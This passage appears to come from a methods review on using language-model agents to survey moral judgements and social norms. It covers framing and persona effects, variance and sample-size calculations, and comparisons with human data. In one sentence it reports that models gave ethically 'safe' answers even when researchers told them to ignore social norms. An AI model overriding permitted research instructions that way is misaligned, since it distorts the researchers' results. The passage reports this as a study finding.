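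All nine models called third-person sentences fair more often than second-person ones. Based on the published differences, the gap was about 12 percentage points for Grok, the most accurate model. It was 36 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Fernandes and colleagues suggest this is because training text addressed to "you" contains many warnings and reprimands, but they did not test this. Eight of the models, including Grok, also called singular sentences fair more often than plural ones, mostly by 5 points or less.

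Gender also had a large effect. Every model judged sentences about women to be fair more often than sentences about men. Most models judged sentences about non-binary people to be fair most often, at a rate 10 points higher than for men with GPT-4o mini and 30 points higher with Llama 3.1 8B.

In the first- and second-person gender variants, the researchers added phrases such as "as a man" or "as a non-binary person". "You, as a man, deserve a raise" can imply that being a man is part of the reason, and a model might reject that reason without being biased against men. The pronoun variants don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that irrelevant wording affects the verdict.

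Accuracy scores can hide a shift in how often a model calls sentences fair. Grok correctly judged 74.6% of the sentences marked as being about men and 73.7% of those about non-binary people, a difference that could be chance. When a model calls more sentences fair, it gets more of the fair ones right and more of the unfair ones wrong, and in a balanced set these effects nearly cancel out.

### Who tells the story, and when the verdict comes

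Longer stories allow larger changes in presentation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from Reddit's forum for judging personal disputes. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts, and four other models judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was to blame.

A surface edit might add a sentence about the weather. A change in point of view might turn "I dated my ex for around 7 months" into "The main person dated their partner for around 7 months". In a test of procedure, the model read the same story but had to explain its view before giving a verdict instead of afterwards. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

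| Model | Same prompt, three runs | Surface edit | Point of view | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits changed verdicts no more than chance would. The comparison slightly favours the models because the first column counts any disagreement among three runs. If each run has a 3% chance of giving a different verdict, three runs will disagree almost 9% of the time, but one further run will differ from the majority only 3% of the time. Surface edits may therefore have had a small effect.

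The larger figure for point of view covers two kinds of rewriting. Putting the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. Keeping the first person but removing the forum's slang, so that a post ended with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual, cruder question, changed 21.3%. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require a different narrator. It may occur because the rewritten posts no longer match the style of the forum, where the models had probably seen many similar posts with verdicts attached. The instructions to the judging models also changed to suit each format, which could account for some of the difference.

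Verdicts changed most often when the models had spread the blame or excused everybody. Across all the rewritings, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0% of the time by one of the study's counts and 30.2% by another, while verdicts that blamed only the other person changed 8.9% of the time. Verdicts were also more likely to change after rewriting if the model had wavered when it saw the same text repeatedly, as the formula for framing and indecision would predict. In 58% of the changes, the model switched between blaming the narrator and not blaming them.

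Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe procedure as the strongest influence, but they measured it on a different set of cases, in which GPT-4.1's initial verdicts were split equally among the four types. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other person, and these were the most stable. The balanced set therefore contained a larger share of unstable cases, so its 22.8% figure cannot show that the order of verdict and explanation matters as much as the point of view.

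Moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate text that sets up the conversation, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's, although this purely technical change ought to make no difference. Asking for an explanation first led to more verdicts of shared blame or no blame, 20.5% compared with 15.2%. It is less clear that this change should have no effect, since people too may judge better if they think before answering.

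The largest shift came when the prompt contained only the story and no request for a verdict. The share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many replies offered support and practical advice. Removing the request changed the task, so a supportive reply is not necessarily a judgement that the narrator was right.

Models built to reason at length also changed their verdicts. Across the procedures, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking changed 19.4% of them overall.

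### When doing nothing leads to a different outcome

It is harder to say whether a change in the default ought to matter. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote pairs of dilemmas such as this one, about a driver who has badly injured a deer:

- A friend who can put the deer down humanely is waiting for your decision. Will you have your friend do it?
- The friend is about to put the deer down. Will you stop your friend?

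Someone who cares only about what happens to the deer should say yes to one question and no to the other. Saying no to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first case and lets it die in the second. Lee and colleagues measured this pattern, which they call omission bias, on 218 pairs.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
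| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Gemini had the lowest omission bias but was less consistent than Llama, because it often intervened in both versions. The rates would be lower for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues chose pairs on which models playing five kinds of moral philosopher had disagreed. The average for eight models was about 30% on those pairs and 12% on a sample of the rest.

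Answering no to both questions is not necessarily a mistake. A person might think it wrong to order a killing and also wrong to overrule a friend who has decided to carry one out. Many moral theories distinguish between doing something and allowing it, and the default determines which of these applies to the agent. The test measures how strongly a model favours inaction, but calling this a bias assumes that only the outcome matters morally.

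Asking the models to reason or to state a moral principle before answering reduced the average rate of double refusals. Asking them to give a tentative answer first and then argue against it increased the rate, perhaps because they defended their first answer.

### Keeping a share or accepting it

*Fair Like Us?* uses two versions of a prompt that ask for different decisions. In both, the model plays one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. One version ends with "Do you find your share acceptable?", and the other asks whether the pirate would keep the share or swap it for someone else's.

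In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and its own share at $73. An equal quarter would be worth $59, so the share is acceptable by that standard. But if another pirate held the diamond, the radio and the map, which the first pirate values at $90, the first could reasonably call its share acceptable and still ask to swap.

| Respondent | Called the share acceptable | Kept the share |
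|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 14B | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

Asking whether a share was acceptable, rather than whether the respondent would want to swap it, changed people's answers more than any model's. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered both questions similarly because they seldom accepted a share they would have wanted to swap. A researcher who asked only about swapping would conclude that these two models judge shares much as people do, but their answers about acceptability differed from people's by more than 40 points.

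In their written reasoning, Phi-4 and the two DeepSeek models applied different standards depending on what they could see and what they were asked. When they could see only their own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total. When they could see every share and how the others valued them, they mostly checked whether they would envy anyone. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered only what they would gain. The exception was a division that gave nobody reason to envy anyone, for which they cited the absence of envy whichever question they were asked.

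DeepSeek-R1 kept more shares than it called acceptable. This seems odd because a selfish pirate with less than a quarter of the total could always gain by swapping, since at least one of the other three shares must be worth more than a quarter. But DeepSeek-R1 was less inclined to make swaps that would leave the other pirate worse off. Some people even made swaps that benefited the other pirate at their own expense, which most of the models never did.

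A small change of wording can alter the standard a model applies. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" lowered the rate of approval across the models, and people react similarly. This is reasonable, since a person may accept an arrangement they consider unfair. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 12 models could choose either side of a dilemma or an alternative such as a compromise. When the prompt specified part of what a good answer is, by instructing the models to look for an option that was ethical, practical and able to resolve the conflict, all 12 chose the alternatives more often than when it named no criteria.

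Adding a narrator's opinion changes the evidence as well as the wording. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's cases, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody at first, but three blamed him after an edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The models may have been reacting to the tone, but the man's certainty that he did nothing wrong is also evidence of how he treats her.

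### Recognising a famous experiment

A model may also answer differently because the prompt resembles an experiment described in its training text. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, for example, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and many went along with the group. An agent that does the same may be yielding to the majority or reproducing a result described in many psychology textbooks.

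To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher can tell the agent in one version that it is taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment, and in another present the same task as a routine check of perception. The researcher also runs each version once with the original lines and once with new material that has the same structure, such as strings of invented symbols.

The same design would suit Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, because an agent could have learned from its training text which principle the students usually chose. The disguised version would leave out the veil of ignorance and any mention of justice, and the new material might be about dividing water among farms instead of income among households.

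| Where the agents choose the average with a floor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only when the prompt names the experiment | They are giving the answer they associate with the name |
| Only with the original material | They are repeating a memorised result |
| In all four versions | Neither the name nor the familiar details are necessary |

None of these patterns is conclusive. A capable model might recognise the structure of an experiment even when all its details are changed. Naming the experiment can also work as an instruction, since an agent that has never read about Asch could still infer what it should do from the phrase "conformity experiment". A useful control is to give the task the wrong name. If agents conform when the prompt calls a line-matching task a conformity experiment but not when it calls it a memory experiment, they are responding to the name. New material can also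 be harder to understand, so the researcher needs to check that agents can do the task when there is no group pressure.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025 to reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers. However, a model that had never seen a particular post could still recognise the type of question, the forum and the kind of verdict its users tend to give.

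## Comparing the effects of model, persona and language in one design

Most studies so far changed one part of an agent survey and kept the rest fixed. Their results are hard to rank because a shift of 24 percentage points in a driving dilemma and a shift of 0.9 points on a questionnaire have no common unit. To find out whether the model, the persona or the language matters most, a researcher has to vary all three in one study, with the same questions and the same measure.

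### Chinese and American models

Haslett and colleagues varied model, persona and language in one study of ten Chinese and ten American models from 2025 or earlier, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Each model answered the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the 19 World Values Survey items about justifiable actions. The models answered in English and in Chinese, with a Chinese persona, an American persona or none. The researchers averaged 20 runs in each condition and compared the averages with the answers of individual Chinese and American people, 1,032 for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 5,165 for the World Values Survey items.

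They first standardised each set of ratings by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then calculated the cosine similarity between a model's standardised ratings (a) and a person's (b):

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / [√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²)]

On standardised ratings, this equals the ordinary correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the two patterns match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

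The following ratings are invented and use the World Values Survey's ten-point scale.

| | Person | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cheating | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Divorce | 6 | 9 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Death penalty | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Cosine similarity to the person | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Straight-line distance from the person | | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Models A and B both have a perfect similarity score, although model A is three points more lenient than the person about every action and model B hardly distinguishes between the three actions. Model C has the lowest score, but its ratings are much closer to the person's than model A's are. Haslett and colleagues standardised the ratings because the questionnaires are meant to show which values matter more than others, and a general tendency to give high ratings can distort that comparison. But if Chinese prompts made a model two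 points more lenient about all 19 actions, their measure would show no change.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Without a persona, their similarity to Chinese participants was 0.30 lower than to Americans on the World Values Survey items, and about 0.18 lower on the moral foundations. The table shows how much similarity rose when the language, the persona or the model's country of origin matched the human group. The last row is a new calculation from the published coefficients.

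| What matched the human group | World Values Survey | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Persona | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Model's country of origin | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| All three, compared with none | 0.096 | 0.037 |

By this estimate, a Chinese model with a Chinese persona and a Chinese questionnaire would still be more similar to Americans, by roughly 0.2 on the World Values Survey items and 0.14 on the moral foundations.

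Part of the gap comes from the human samples. On the moral foundations, the Chinese participants' average ratings were slightly closer to the ratings of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. This could happen if the Chinese participants differed more from one another, because any single set of ratings would then match them less well. All 20 models had a larger gap than the Chinese average did, so they do lean towards American answers, but the 0.18 figure overstates how much.

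Haslett and colleagues also removed parts of each questionnaire to see what caused the gap. Items about care accounted for about a third of the gap on the moral foundations questionnaire, because Americans and models rated them highly and Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. On the World Values Survey, the item on homosexuality contributed the most, but only about a tenth of the gap, followed by corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming benefits without being entitled to them.

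The effect of the model's origin is less certain than it looks from its p-value (about 5 × 10⁻¹³ on the World Values Survey). The regression treated every pairing of a participant with a model as a separate case, giving nearly 88,000 cases in each condition. But only 17 models, eight Chinese and nine American, answered all the items in this part of the study, and adding participants provides no new evidence about how Chinese models in general differ from American ones. The effects of language and persona are more certain because each model was compared with itself across languages and personas.

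*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reached the contrary conclusion that models reflect the values of the country where their developers work. For example, US models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while Chinese models tended to disagree. The study used two models per country and prompted each pair in its own country's language, so it could not separate the effect of origin from that of language. With only four models, chance alone would place both US models above or both below the two Chinese models on a given value one time in three.

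### What agents would do and what they think others approve of

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) studied conflicts between a local custom and a personal preference. In one scenario, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine can finish the meal and compliment the host, as custom suggests, or leave some food on the plate to signal satisfaction. For part of the study, 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States were asked what they would do in such scenarios and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate.

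Six models answered the same questions in English, with and without personas that specified a country, age and gender. The models were GPT-5.4-mini and five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Each family had only one model, so "model family" here means the individual model.

To compare the factors, Borah and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted whether each answer followed the custom. They then removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became, using the deviance:

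deviance = −2 × [sum, over all answers, of ln(predicted probability of the answer given)]

Suppose one model follows the custom in 90 of 100 answers and another in 50 of 100. A regression that includes the model as a predictor gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and its deviance is 203.6. Without this predictor, the regression gives 0.7 for both models and its deviance is 244.3. Dropping the predictor adds 40.7 to the deviance. If each model had given 200 answers in the same proportions, dropping it would add 81.4. Because this increase grows with the number of answers, it shows how much a factor improves the predictions in one dataset, but researchers can't compare its size across studies.

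| Factor dropped | Increase in deviance: own behaviour | Increase in deviance: what others approve of |
|---|---|---|
| Country where the scenario takes place | 1,312.7 | 327.0 |
| Model family | 965.9 | 338.0 |
| Persona's country | 92.2 | 0.00 |
| Persona's age and gender | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Whether there was a persona | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Age and gender of the other person in the scenario | 0.00 | 0.00 |

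At face value, the persona's country affected what agents would do but not their judgements of what others would approve of, while the model strongly affected both.

The zeros should be interpreted cautiously, because even a useless factor normally improves the fit slightly by chance, by about four points if it has five categories. An exact zero more likely means that the other terms in the regression contained the same information. For example, a variable that lists the persona's country, with "none" as one option, also shows whether there was a persona. This overlap doesn't easily explain the zero for the persona's country on the second question, because country had a clear effect on the first. That zero may reflect a problem with the fit.

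Other figures in the study support a weaker version of the claim. Borah and colleagues gave each model 20 personas per scenario and counted how many of its 20 answers matched its most common one. Agreement averaged 96.4% on what others approve of and 90.7% on the agent's own behaviour. Personas therefore changed only a few answers about the agent's own behaviour.

This difference is reasonable because the second question concerns the opinions of people in the situation, and the scenario names the country. An agent playing a Brazilian has no obvious reason to describe Ukrainian table manners differently from an agent playing an Indian. But real participants' countries did affect their answers to both questions, and the agents largely didn't reproduce this disagreement about what was appropriate.

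The effect of the model also depends heavily on one of the six models. The table shows how often agents with personas chose the personal preference over the custom.

| Model | Own behaviour | What others approve of |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.9% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 45.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3% | 11.2% |

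On the second question, five models are within seven percentage points of one another, and OLMo is far above them. OLMo also strongly favoured option B. In a separate check, it judged the custom appropriate 65% of the time when the custom was option A and 98% when it was option B. Its higher result may therefore partly reflect this bias rather than a different judgement of social norms.

### Why the rankings differ

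Language and persona had larger effects than the model in the study by Haslett and colleagues, while the model had a much larger effect than the persona in *Whose Norms?* by Borah and colleagues. The results are compatible, mainly because "model" means something different in each study. Haslett and colleagues estimated the effect of a model's country of origin. If two Chinese models had similarities of 0.2 and 0.6 to some group of people, and two American models had 0.3 and 0.5, both pairs would average 0.4, so the effect of origin would be zero even though the choice of model mattered a great deal. Borah and colleagues compared individual models, so their estimate included these differences. Their study can't rank language because all the prompts were in English.

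The studies also measured different outcomes. Deviance reflects any change in the answers that the regression can predict, whereas similarity rises only if the answers move closer to those of a particular group of people. A persona could therefore change many answers without raising the similarity score.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured the shift in models' answers separately from the gain in their match with people's answers. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, with and without personas from 13 countries. The shift is the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and its answer in English without a persona. The gain is how much closer the model's answer moved to those of people from the persona's country or, if there was no persona, those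 of people who took the survey in that language. A negative gain means the model's answer moved away from theirs.

| Model | Shift: local language | Shift: local language and persona | Gain: local language | Gain: local language and persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | 0.193 | −0.005 | 0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.192 | −0.010 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.216 | 0.012 | 0.059 |
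| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | 0.216 | −0.034 | 0.020 |

Changing the language alone moved the answers more than half as far as changing the language and adding a persona, but on three of the four models it moved them slightly away from people's answers. Doing both reduced the distance from people's answers by only 6% to 16%. On every model except Claude, asking in the third person how someone from the country would answer reduced that distance more than the persona did.

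Language therefore seems to matter for how much the agents' judgements change, but not for how closely they match people's. Haslett and colleagues did find that language improved this match, but their standardised scores leave out overall shifts in the ratings, whereas the distances that Wedgwood and colleagues used include them.

The ranking of factors can depend on the measure used, even within one dataset. In the main test of *Whose Norms?*, the share of answers favouring the personal preference ranged from 0.8% to 34.2% across models and from 2.7% to 35.2% across the countries where the scenarios took place. These ranges are almost equally wide. But Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was about three times as high for model (0.35) as for country (0.12), because most countries' shares were well inside the extremes. A claim that one factor "matters most" should state the measure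 and the range of models, personas and languages compared.

### Splitting a judgement into parts

A more useful approach is to estimate every factor's contribution in the same units. A single rating can be written as a sum:

Y = μ + M + P + L + MP + ML + PL + MPL + e

Here μ is the average of all ratings. M is how far the model's ratings tend to lie above or below that average, and P and L are the same for the persona and the language. The terms with two or three letters are interactions, which are the effects of a combination that can't be predicted from the separate effects. The last term, e, is the random variation between repeated answers from the same agent. The robustness score that Costa and colleagues use depends on the size of e, and their susceptibility score depends on P and MP.

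Interactions can be larger than the main effects. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a conflict with a manager. The user named a country and wrote in either English or a language of that country. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first).

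| Model | Effect of the local language | Difference from the average effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.09 | +0.06 | 0.097 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.14 | +0.11 | 0.034 |

The average effect of language was only 0.03, because the local language made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more so. The average alone would therefore suggest that language hardly mattered. But both effects are small, and the evidence for each is weak. Under the Holm correction for three tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0167 (0.05 / 3) to be significant, and Claude's is slightly above that. The country was also the user's rather than a persona's, so agents that play someone from that country might respond differently.

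Once researchers have estimated how much each term varies, they can use the same equation to predict how precise a new study would be. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated scores for 120 requests written by learners of English. Models rate how appropriately each learner asks a professor for more time. The ratings from any one model and prompt were highly consistent from run to run (0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But different models ranked the requests differently, so a single rating from one model and one prompt had a reliability of only 0.74 as a guide to the ratings other suitable models and prompts would give. Using five runs of the same model and prompt raised this to 0.78, while using four ratings from two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

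### What a thousand agents are worth

The largest mistake in counting agents is to treat agents on the same model as independent. In an invented example, a researcher estimates the average rating that language-model agents give an item by running 1,000 agents on each of three models. The variance between models is 0.25, and the remaining variance, from personas and noise, totals 1.

If the 3,000 agents were independent, the standard error of their average would be

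√(1.25 / 3,000) = 0.020

But the agents on one model all share the same M, so the model variance averages out over three models, not 3,000 agents:

√(0.25 / 3 + 1 / 3,000) = √0.0837 = 0.289

The correct standard error is 14 times as large as the one first calculated. The effective sample size is the total variance divided by the square of the correct standard error, which is 1.25 / 0.0837 = 14.9. The 3,000 agents therefore provide about as much information as 15 independent ones.

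More agents on the same models would barely help, as the table shows.

| Models | Agents per model | Total agents | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.289 | 15 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.289 | 15 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 0.159 | 49 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.122 | 83 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.093 | 144 |

Four hundred agents on 20 models give a better estimate than 300,000 agents on three. Models account for 20% of the variance in this example (0.25 of 1.25), so the agents on one model, however many there are, provide no more information than five independent agents (1.25 / 0.25). *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a model share of 36% in a memory task with six models. With that share, the limit would be fewer than three independent agents per model.

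Even the larger standard error understates the uncertainty when there are only three models, because three values give a poor estimate of how much models vary. A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. With three models it extends 4.3 standard errors, or 1.24 points in this example, so the interval covers about 62% of a scale from 1 to 5. In Kishore's simulation, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

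All this applies if the three models represent language models in general. A researcher who cares only about those three can treat them as fixed, and the standard error is then √(1 / 3,000), or 0.018. That may be enough for a company that has chosen three models for its product, but the company couldn't apply the result to a fourth model, or safely to the next version of one of the three. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating one model's replies as separate participants makes confidence intervals too narrow. A paper makes this mistake if it reports the small standard error but draws conclusions about "AI agents" in general.

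### Spending a budget

If models vary as much as in the example, researchers should add models before adding agents. They should also choose models from different developers, since several versions of one product provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

The next rule is to cross the factors, so that every persona runs on every model in every language. This cancels out much of the variation between models. Suppose the researcher wants to compare two personas, that noise has a variance of 1, and that the persona's effect differs between models only slightly (an MP variance of 0.02). If both personas run on the same three models with 1,000 answers each, each model's M is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. The standard error of the difference is

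√(2 × 0.02 / 3 + 2 × 1 / 3,000) = 0.118

If each persona runs on its own set of three models, M doesn't cancel and the standard error rises to 0.425. For the same reason, Haslett and colleagues could estimate the effects of language and persona better than the effect of a model's origin, since no model can be both Chinese and American.

The right balance still depends on the task. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a test in which three models judged whether other models' replies were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the result, and changes in prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats reduced it by only another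 5%, at 120 times the original cost. But on a multiple-choice knowledge test, the questions accounted for most of the variance, so adding questions helped most.

Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot study that varies everything the researcher might change, then calculating where more requests would help. For the main comparisons, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises basing the sample size on the number of independent units rather than the number of replies. But a pilot can miss a factor. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) resampled earlier data to check how precision changed with the number of agents and trials, but those data came from an older wording of the prompts, and the study had to assume that the variance would stay the same.

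A crossed survey need not be larger than existing ones. Suppose a researcher uses 12 models, 50 personas, 20 items and two runs. The persona and the question each appear in three versions, one in English and two in independent Spanish translations, which makes nine combinations. The total is 12 × 50 × 20 × 2 × 9, or 216,000 requests, less than half the 450,000 that Costa and colleagues' design required for 15 models. The survey would separate the effect of the persona language from that of the question language and show whether either depends on the model.

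### Versions, translations and choices made in advance

A model's name alone does not identify the version tested. Jeripity Venkata gave dated versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, which anyone can request for as long as the developers offer them, but listed Gemini 2.5 Flash without a date. Kishore recommends recording the exact version and date of access, keeping all raw replies, and using downloadable models where possible, since these stay available after their developers stop offering them.

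Using two translations per language, as in the plan above, lets a researcher measure how much the answers depend on the translator. If the answers to two Spanish versions differ from each other as much as either set differs from the English answers, the result is weak evidence about the effect of Spanish. Won and Hu instead repeated their main analyses using only the questions that kept a similarity of at least 0.95 in meaning after translation into the other language and back. Of 60 differences between the persona and the native language, 59 kept their direction, which is reassuring, at least about gross translation errors.

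The researcher should also choose the main comparison before collecting any answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) repeated a well-known simulation of survey respondents with many reasonable combinations of settings. Some reproduced the relationships between people's answers fairly well, while others did much worse or produced no usable data. Settings that did well on one feature of the human data generally did no better on others, so no single combination was best. Messing cites a related finding that, in research using models to label texts, someone who chose the model and prompt dishonestly could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

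Researchers can leave less room for this by writing a plan that names one or a few main comparisons, the models, the exclusion rules and the treatment of refusals. They can still explore other settings but should label those results as exploratory. The layer-by-layer documentation that Deck and colleagues ask for in NormCoRe could serve as the plan's outline if researchers completed it before the study.

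The last rule is to publish the result for every combination of model, persona and language, along with the number of refusals and unreadable replies, because an average can hide opposite effects in different models. In *Whose Norms?*, adding a persona raised the share of agents that would follow their own preference only slightly on average, from 32.6% to 34.4%. But the share nearly doubled for GPT-5.4-mini, from 13.6% to 26.4%, and fell for Llama 3.1, from 24.4% to 18.6%.

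## What agent surveys can show about human norms

A well-designed agent survey gives a precise estimate of how agents answer, but only data from people can show whether people would answer the same way. Several large studies have compared agents' answers with people's across hundreds of experiments, survey questions and everyday situations.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence that agents can stand in for people comes from experiments in which participants read different versions of a story and then answer questions about it. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials from 154 such experiments in psychology and management. They counted an effect as replicated if GPT-4's answers differed significantly between versions in the same direction as people's. GPT-4 replicated 317 of 417 main effects, or 76%.

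The final version of the study covered 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the three models replicated 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions between factors.

In the GPT-4 data, the odds of replication were 46% lower for effects that involved ethics and 76% lower for those that involved race or ethnicity. An effect that otherwise had a 76% chance of replicating would have about a 63% chance if it involved ethics and a 43% chance if it involved race or ethnicity. Li, one of the researchers, attributes this to developers' safeguards, because the models tended to choose ethically "safe" answers even when told to ignore social norms.

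A replication is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-4 often showed a significant effect even when the original study had not (72% of the time). The published rates imply that of every 100 effects tested, about 77 were significant in people, and that GPT-4 showed a significant effect for about 70 of those 77 and 17 of the other 23. Knowing that GPT-4 showed an effect therefore raises the chance that people showed one too only from 77% to 80% (70 in 87). Cui and colleagues note that some of the extra effects may be real but too weak for the human studies to detect.

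*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) tested how well GPT-4 could predict the size of experimental effects. The study used 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. GPT-4 simulated the answers of similar samples, and the differences between conditions in these answers served as its predictions. They were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. They remained accurate for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results cannot explain the success.

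*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predicted effects and the actual effects. That figure combines all topics, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4 did on moral questions. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size overall, and GPT-4 overestimated them. Its correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

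Language models also had trouble with moral topics outside surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the results of 276 field experiments, with particular difficulty on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

Even if agents perfectly predicted the effects found in experiments, that would not show that they can replace people in a survey of norms. Suppose people rate the acceptability of an act as 4 in one version of a story and 5 in another, while agents rate it 2 and 3. The agents predict the effect of the change exactly, because their ratings are two points too low in both versions. But a survey of norms is meant to measure the ratings themselves.

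### Too little disagreement

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 people in Singapore's World Values Survey sample. Each persona combined 14 facts about a real respondent, such as age, religion, job and main language at home. GPT-5.4 answered as each persona 30 times, which produced 60,360 simulated respondents. The table shows some of the 19 ethical items, rated on a scale where 10 means always justifiable.

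| Action | People's average | Agents' average | People's standard deviation | Agents' standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 |
| Euthanasia | 4.06 | 4.34 | 3.17 | 1.18 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| Claiming benefits without entitlement | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Taking bribes | 1.39 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.00 |
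| A man beating his wife | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.00 |

The agents' averages on the ethical items typically differed from people's by about a third of a human standard deviation, but the agents matched the spread of people's answers much less well. Across these items and eight on immigration, the agents' standard deviations averaged only 24% of people's. On seven serious wrongs, including theft, terrorism and the last three in the table, the agents' answers did not vary. Putting all the questions in one prompt halved the cost and gave similar results.

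Agents' average rating can be close to the human average even when the agents leave out an important minority. If 90% of people rate the acceptability of domestic violence 1 and 10% rate it 4, the human average is 1.3. Agents that all answer 1 are off by only 0.3, but a researcher couldn't use them to study who tolerates domestic violence.

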